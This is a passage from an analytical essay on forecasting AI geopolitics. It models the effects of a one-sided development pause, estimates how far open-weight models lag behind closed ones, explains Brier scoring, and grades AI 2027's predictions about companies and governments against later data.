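The main example covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of January 1, 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With 65 types of action and at most five events, the program could reach eight of these combinations, and the run took about eight seconds on a laptop. Five pairs of countries are at war in at least one of the eight stories. By January 2026, three of those pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

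These countries were already hostile or tense in 2021, so nobody would have picked five of the 15 pairs at random, which would have had only about a 2% chance of including all three real wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

The stories are less accurate than the list of wars. In the program's story of Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help against Russia and then threatens Russia. In its simplest story of a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, whereas the United States struck first in June 2025. A modeller should therefore treat each story as one possible route and look for others, especially if she wants to know how to prevent the outcome.

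The limit on events also affects the results. Raising it from five to seven increases the number of outcomes from eight to 11, including one in which Russia is at war with Ukraine while Iran is at war with the United States, as really happened. In a second example, about shipping, the program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 because reaching them takes more than five events. It also missed a shipping company's decision to send cargo across Panama by rail, because nobody had included railways among the possible actions.

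Abdelwahed and colleagues haven't applied the method to AI. An analyst who did might define outcomes by who first reaches a given capability, whether there is a treaty and whether there is a war. She would probably need far more than five events, since *AI 2027* has more than that before its two endings diverge. Players in a tabletop exercise could suggest actions for her list.

### What a one-sided pause would achieve

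After reducing the number of combinations, the modeller can test which choices matter. The following example uses made-up numbers on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

Suppose the leading developer is 15 points below a dangerous threshold and gains 15 points a year. This is close to the recent pace of about 13 points a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Suppose also that a follower is 5 points behind and improves at the same rate. Without a pause, the leader reaches the threshold in month 12 and the follower in month 16.

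Now suppose the leader pauses for a year, starting immediately, and the follower doesn't. The leader then reaches the threshold in month 24, but the follower still reaches it in month 16. The 12-month pause delays the first crossing of the threshold by only four months and puts the follower ahead.

The result changes if the follower has been making progress by copying the leader. It catches up with the paused leader in month 4. If its pace then halves because it has no one to copy, it needs another 24 months for the last 15 points and would reach the threshold in month 28. The leader resumes in month 12 and reaches the threshold first, in month 24, so the pause delays the threshold by a full year.

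| | Follower keeps its pace | Follower's pace halves once it has no one to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader doesn't pause | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Leader pauses for a year | Month 16 | Month 24 |

The follower's dependence matters only if the pause is longer than the follower's lag. With a lag of four months, a pause of up to four months delays the threshold by the full length of the pause in both columns. The companies' own pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks, so on these numbers they would have shortened a leader's lead but not eliminated it.

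A pause could also speed up the follower. If the leader stopped renting some of its chips during the pause and the follower used them to progress 25% faster, the follower would reach the threshold in just under 13 months. The leader's year-long pause would then delay reaching the threshold by less than a month.

### Splitting the variance

A modeller can use variance-based sensitivity analysis to measure how much each assumption contributes to the spread of results. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For each assumption, she calculates

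share explained = variance of the average results for that assumption's values ÷ total variance.

If the four combinations in the table are equally likely, the calculation goes like this:

1. The mean is month 16. The results are 4, 4, 0 and 8 months away from it, so the variance is (16 + 16 + 0 + 64) ÷ 4, or 24.
2. The average is month 12 without a pause and month 20 with one. The variance of these two averages is 16, so the pause explains 67% of the total.
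3. The average is month 14 if the follower keeps its pace and month 18 if it depends on the leader. The variance of these is 4, so dependence explains 17%.
4. The remaining 4, another 17%, is the interaction between the two. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

The interaction exists because the follower's dependence has no effect without a pause and an eight-month effect with one.

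*Europe 2031* changes only one assumption, Europe's policy, between its main story and its epilogue. Changing one assumption at a time is simpler, but here it would miss the interaction. Starting from no pause and an independent follower, the modeller would find that making the follower dependent changes nothing and that a pause adds four months. She would conclude that the follower's dependence doesn't matter, and would predict month 16 if both assumptions changed, when the correct result is month 24.

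If she had started with a dependent follower, the pause would have added 12 months instead of four. Both figures are correct, but each applies to only one kind of follower.

The shares of the variance depend on the probabilities as well as the results. If there is only a 10% chance of a pause, but still a 50% chance that the follower is dependent, the pause explains 78% of the variance, dependence 2% and the interaction 20%. A modeller who looked only at the 2% might drop dependence from the model, even though it would still determine whether the pause worked in the one case in ten where it happened.

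This way of splitting the variance also assumes that the two choices are independent. They may well be correlated, because a leader has a better reason to pause when it knows that its rivals can't go on without it. In the extreme case, the leader pauses exactly when the follower is dependent. The threshold then falls in month 12 or month 24, and no calculation can divide the difference between the two assumptions, because they always change together. Correlation between actors affects which assumptions look important, as well as the forecast itself.

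The same approach works with six actors if a computer can run the model, using all 4,096 combinations or a random sample of them if each run is slow. People can write only a few scenarios by hand, so it matters more which ones they choose. Two scenarios that change everything at once, like Anthropic's, can't show whether the two most important choices interact, but four scenarios that cover every combination of those choices, as in the table, can.

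### How far behind the followers are

The 5-point gap in the example is four months of progress at 15 points a year. That matches one of Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but there are several, collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

| Published | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
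| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The last two estimates measure particular skills, so they don't show that the gap has widened since May. A modeller should choose the lag that fits her threshold. For example, a scenario about AI-assisted hacking should probably use a lag of six or seven months.

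The lag affects how much each assumption in the example matters. The next table repeats the calculation with only the lag changed.

| Follower's lag | Threshold if the leader pauses and the follower keeps its pace | Pause explains | Dependence explains | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 15 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 4 months | Month 16 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 7 months | Month 19 | 88% | 6% | 6% |

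When the follower is further behind, a pause achieves more even if the follower is independent, so dependence makes less difference.

Converting between months and points isn't straightforward. Epoch AI first estimated the lag at three months or around 7 points, and later at four months or 8 points. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap would take more than six months to close. The two measures can differ because the best score rises in jumps when developers release new models, and because a lag in months describes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The example depends instead on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

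*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses another index, shows the difference. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. A modeller who took 3.4 months as GLM's distance from the frontier would probably make the follower catch up too soon. An 8-point gap is the more cautious choice for the example, and it would put the threshold just after month 18 if the follower kept its pace.

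The leader's nearest rival may also be another closed developer. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, each about 3 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored nearly 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Going by these scores, Google or Anthropic could have caught up in two to three months if OpenAI had paused alone. The uncertainty ranges for all three American models overlap, so their order isn't certain. If every American company paused, Chinese developers would be the followers, and the longer lag would be the right one to use.

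### Whether followers need someone to copy

Followers can depend on a leader by training on its models' answers, which developers call distillation, by using its models to help with their own research, or by relying on the same suppliers. In the example, only the first two would slow a follower after it caught up, since a pause in training doesn't stop anyone from buying chips.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on all of these. It accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that lets companies avoid investing in their own data. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained a model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation too,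 but they share Anthropic's commercial interest in stopping it. If accurate, these reports show that copying happens, but not how much slower the followers would be without it.

If China was four months behind in May 2026 and American models gain 15 points a year, Anthropic's own forecast implies that losing access to American chips and models would cut the followers' pace to between a sixth and two-thirds of the leader's. Chinese models would gain only 10 points a year if the lead grew to 12 months two years later, and only 2.5 if it grew to 24 months. The halving in the example falls within this range, but the range reflects the expectations of a company with a stake in the outcome, and it includes the effect of losing chips.

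It is hard to tell from Epoch AI's estimates of general capability whether followers are copying the leader. One estimate put open-weight models three months behind, and the next put them four months behind. We would expect a fairly steady lag if followers were copying, because they would speed up whenever the leader did and could never overtake it. But independent developers with similar methods and similar growth in compute would also stay about the same distance apart.

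Past data also can't show directly what happens when a follower runs out of models to copy, because the open-weight developers in these comparisons always had a better closed model ahead of them. Leaders have kept improving with nobody ahead of them, so progress without a model to copy is clearly possible, but they had far more compute than most followers. A Chinese developer that caught up with a paused American leader might slow down because it had fewer chips, even if it had never copied anything.

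Better evidence could come from cases where a leader restricts access to its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which made it harder for others to train on the model's answers. If followers depend mainly on distillation, their lag should grow some months after such a restriction, especially in the skills that leaders restrict most. The longer lag in cyber capabilities fits this prediction, but open-weight developers may put less effort into training their models to hack.

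## Checking forecasts about particular actors

To test whether followers depend on copying, a forecaster has to state in advance which followers should fall further behind after a leader restricts its best model, by how much, by what date and on whose measure. Scenario writers rarely make such specific predictions about governments and companies, partly because the detail makes a story hard to read.

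### Turning a sentence into a forecast

In mid-2026 of *AI 2027*, as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it, China's leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research". One grader might accept a speech as fulfilling this, while another waited for companies to merge. A version that both would grade the same way needs five parts:

| Part | In the scenario | In a scorable forecast |
|---|---|---|
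| Actor | The General Secretary | China's central government |
| Act | Sets nationalisation in motion | Orders at least two of Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent to pool their chips or researchers in one organisation |
| Date | Mid-2026 | By July 31, 2026 |
| Source | None | A published government document, or reports by two of Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times |
| Probability | None | 30% |

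The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared error of the probability:

score = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. As far as outsiders know, China gave no such order by the deadline, so a forecaster who had said 30% would score 0.09, and one who had said 70% would score 0.49. Anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions.

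Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, where lower is better. If she said 50% to sound bolder, she would expect 0.25, and if she rounded down to zero, she would expect 0.30.

Governments and companies can also act in secret. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China gives the order, and a 60% chance that the named sources would report it in time. The right forecast is then 18%, because the question will be resolved by what the sources report.

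Modellers can test a reaction rule by writing it as a conditional forecast, such as "If OpenAI announces a pause in training of at least three months during 2027, Anthropic or Google will announce one within 60 days." This forecast can be scored only if OpenAI announces such a pause. Modellers should write many of these forecasts, because most of the conditions won't occur.

### Compute shares against the data

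Dean's compute forecast is the easiest part of *AI 2027* to grade because it gives numbers for named companies. His shares are for the ends of 2024 and 2027, while Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. But Dean also projected how much compute the five biggest American buyers would add in 2025, which lets us calculate their shares at the end of that year. Google, for example, would start with 21% of the 8.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide and add 2.2 million, for a total of 4.0 million. That is 22% of the 18 million he expected worldwide by the end of 2025.

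| Share of world AI compute | Dean, end of 2024 to end of 2027 | Dean, around the end of 2025 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, owned | 21% to 18% | 22% | about 25% |
| xAI, owned | 2% to 9% | 8% | about 3% |
| China's four largest firms, owned | 9% to 8% | – | just over 5% for all Chinese customers |
| Leading company, used | 5% to 20% | 9% | about 9% (OpenAI) |

(The last column's figures for xAI and OpenAI divide the compute they used by a world total of 20 million H100e, which is what Epoch AI's figures for Google imply. xAI owned most of what it used.)

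The forecast for Google was close. The 21% and 25% figures for Google's share come from different estimates of who bought what, so they don't show that the share rose when Dean expected it to fall. To test the direction, a grader should compare Google's share at two dates in Epoch AI's series. Dean's forecast of 18% isn't due until the end of 2027.

Dean's figure for the four Chinese firms was probably at least 50% too high. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to any company based in the People's Republic, so the four firms must own less than the category's total. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, but Dean expected most of those to go to other Chinese organisations.

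The scenario uses a broader figure, with China as a whole holding about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Official purchases and the central estimate for smuggling come to about 8%. Chinese companies would have to rent roughly another 4% abroad to reach 12%. Epoch AI's ownership data can't show whether they do, so the fair grade for now is "unknown". In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project still considered 12% reasonable but admitted that it didn't have a great sense of how much compute China has.

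The largest error is for xAI. Dean's figures imply that it would have about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates 0.62 million, with an upper limit of 0.70 million. Part of the gap could be chips that xAI had bought but not yet switched on, which Epoch AI doesn't count. The different definitions of H100e are unlikely to explain much, because xAI bought almost entirely Nvidia chips, for which both definitions give nearly the same count. Dean relied on xAI's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on servers that year, whereas for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta he also had a longer record of spending.

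The forecast of the leading company's compute was very good. Dean gave the company 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, and Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million. But the scenario was wrong to suppose that only one company would have this much, since Google DeepMind probably had almost as much as OpenAI.

### Leaders, mergers and Washington

In *AI 2027*, the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain from late 2025 onward. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the real lead was zero to two months. A reader objected in the comments that they hadn't said which company was leading, and that companies now lead in different areas. Measuring a lead in months does require a single scale for ranking every model, so a scorable forecast would have to name that scale.

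In April 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety nonprofit, had predicted a close race in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response to the scenario that gave the researcher's own views, not the institute's. The researcher called it "very wrong" to assume a front-runner with competitors at least three months behind. The researcher thought that job moves, published results, gossip and espionage would keep followers close to any leader, and expected competitors to be less than two months behind in January 2027.

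AI 2027 described China's position more accurately than it predicted China's decisions. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts the real gap at about seven months. Partly because of this lag, the scenario's General Secretary decides to act. Almost half of China's AI compute soon goes to a DeepCent-led collective, and over 80% of new chips go to a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that none of this seemed to have happened. It added that its researchers aren't China experts but would probably have heard about such moves.

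The MIRI commentary doubted that China would nationalise its AI research so soon. In its view, Chinese leaders liked being fast followers and would accept being slightly behind while building enough infrastructure to match the West. The commentary also expected a stronger China later. If centralisation began by about February 2027, China might equal or even lead the West in overall capability by August, with better algorithms making up for worse hardware.

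The American government does little in the scenario before 2027. In late 2025, OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests. In late 2026, the Defense Department "quietly but significantly" starts giving OpenBrain more contracts, though the department's bureaucracy slows the work. "Quietly but significantly" is too vague to score, but the direction seems right, since four leading developers have dropped earlier bans on military work. Anthropic's decision to give up a Pentagon contract fits less well, because the scenario's Pentagon deals with only one company, which cooperates.

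The more important error by Kokotajlo and colleagues is an omission. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend a model, restricted one of OpenAI's and told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. In the scenario's main story for 2026, no government restricts an AI model. A grader who checks the text line by line will miss this kind of error because there is no sentence to mark wrong. She can catch it by listing the year's most important decisions by governments and companies, then checking how many the scenario included.

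The MIRI commentary also has a mixed record. It called Trump "wildly unpredictable" and rejected the scenario's assumption that he would defer to advisers and avoid harming the leading company, which fits the order against Anthropic. But it also expected governments to be mostly oblivious in July 2027, which already looks doubtful. The commentary gave no probabilities for most of these claims, so we can't use Brier scores to determine whether it was more accurate than the scenario.

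### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for a leading company. Overall, they estimated that reality was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

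That figure depends on how the AI Futures Project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so it averaged within categories first to stop compute from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo handled claims about actors separately, quoting passages from the scenario and adding comments such as "this seems correct" without giving grades. The finding that the leader was only zero to two months ahead therefore didn't affect the 65%, and a finding of a one-year lead wouldn't have either.

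In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. It had also removed the older predictions about benchmarks and compute from the list, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. It didn't grade the prediction for DeepCent's compute because it had too little data. It called the scenario's section on early 2026 "very on-point" and the one on mid-2026, when China wakes up, "more of a miss".

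Pace is a sensible measure for revenue, which tends to pass each threshold eventually. It works less well for decisions, because an actor that hasn't done something yet may never do it. A grader can still use pace to set a deadline for a decision. The scenario's Chinese merger begins about 15 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace it would begin after 20 months (December 2026), and at 65% after 23 months (March 2027). If China's companies are still separate in the summer of 2027, slow progress will no longer be a good explanation, and the grader should conclude that the scenario was wrong about what China would choose.

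### Resolved questions elsewhere

A few forecasts about actors from other sources have also come due. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard within a year. Its 2026 edition counts the prediction as correct, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place in July on the web development leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The report acknowledges that Kimi K3 led on only one kind of task, which wouldn't have been enough if the prediction had specified an overall ranking.

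The State of AI Report has published grades for 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It is hard to tell whether this is good because the forecasts came without probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if everyone else had given the events a 20% chance, but poor if everyone had expected them.

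*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about what companies would do. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to change the criteria later.

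Expert surveys could provide better data because they collect numerical forecasts from many people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one run by AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents forecast about half the combined revenue that the leading AI companies actually earned. A combined figure can't show whether respondents underestimated all the companies or only one or two. Asking about each company separately would have added a few questions and tested whether forecasters can predict differences between them.

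### Why one scenario says little about its method

Claims in a story depend on one another. When China didn't nationalise its AI research, the DeepCent collective, the new site and the redirected chips all failed to appear too, so these are closer to one miss than to four. If *n* claims have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Twelve claims with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two.

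Even an excellent scenario will contain some wrong predictions. If a writer predicts the most likely choice for each of ten independent decisions, and each prediction has an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 11% of the time, and on average two will be wrong. *AI 2027* doesn't give a probability for each decision, so readers can't tell whether it has made more wrong predictions than its writers should have expected.

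Successful scenarios also attract more attention afterwards. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in August 2021, predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports, among other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. This is evidence of his skill, but it is weaker than it seems because few people go back to read the 2021 scenarios that failed.

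A rough calculation shows how many forecasts a useful record would need. Suppose that one forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance to each of a set of events, while another says 50% every time. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25. But the first forecaster scores either 0.09 or 0.49 on each question, a standard deviation of 0.183, so luck could easily hide her advantage in a short contest. For the difference of 0.04 to be twice its standard error, they need

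(2 × 0.183 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 84

independent questions. That is more than the State of AI Report has graded in its whole history.

The record also needs a baseline, because dramatic acts by governments are rare and a forecaster can score well by giving all of them low odds. If one of ten such acts happens, somebody who said 10% for each would get a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the actors. To test whether modelling actors separately improves forecasts, researchers could give the same questions about named governments and companies to two teams, one that models each actor and one that uses only past frequencies and industry-wide trends. An outside group should choose the questions and grade the forecasts, and the exercise should cover several years so that one surprise, such as a war over Taiwan, doesn't decide most of the answers.
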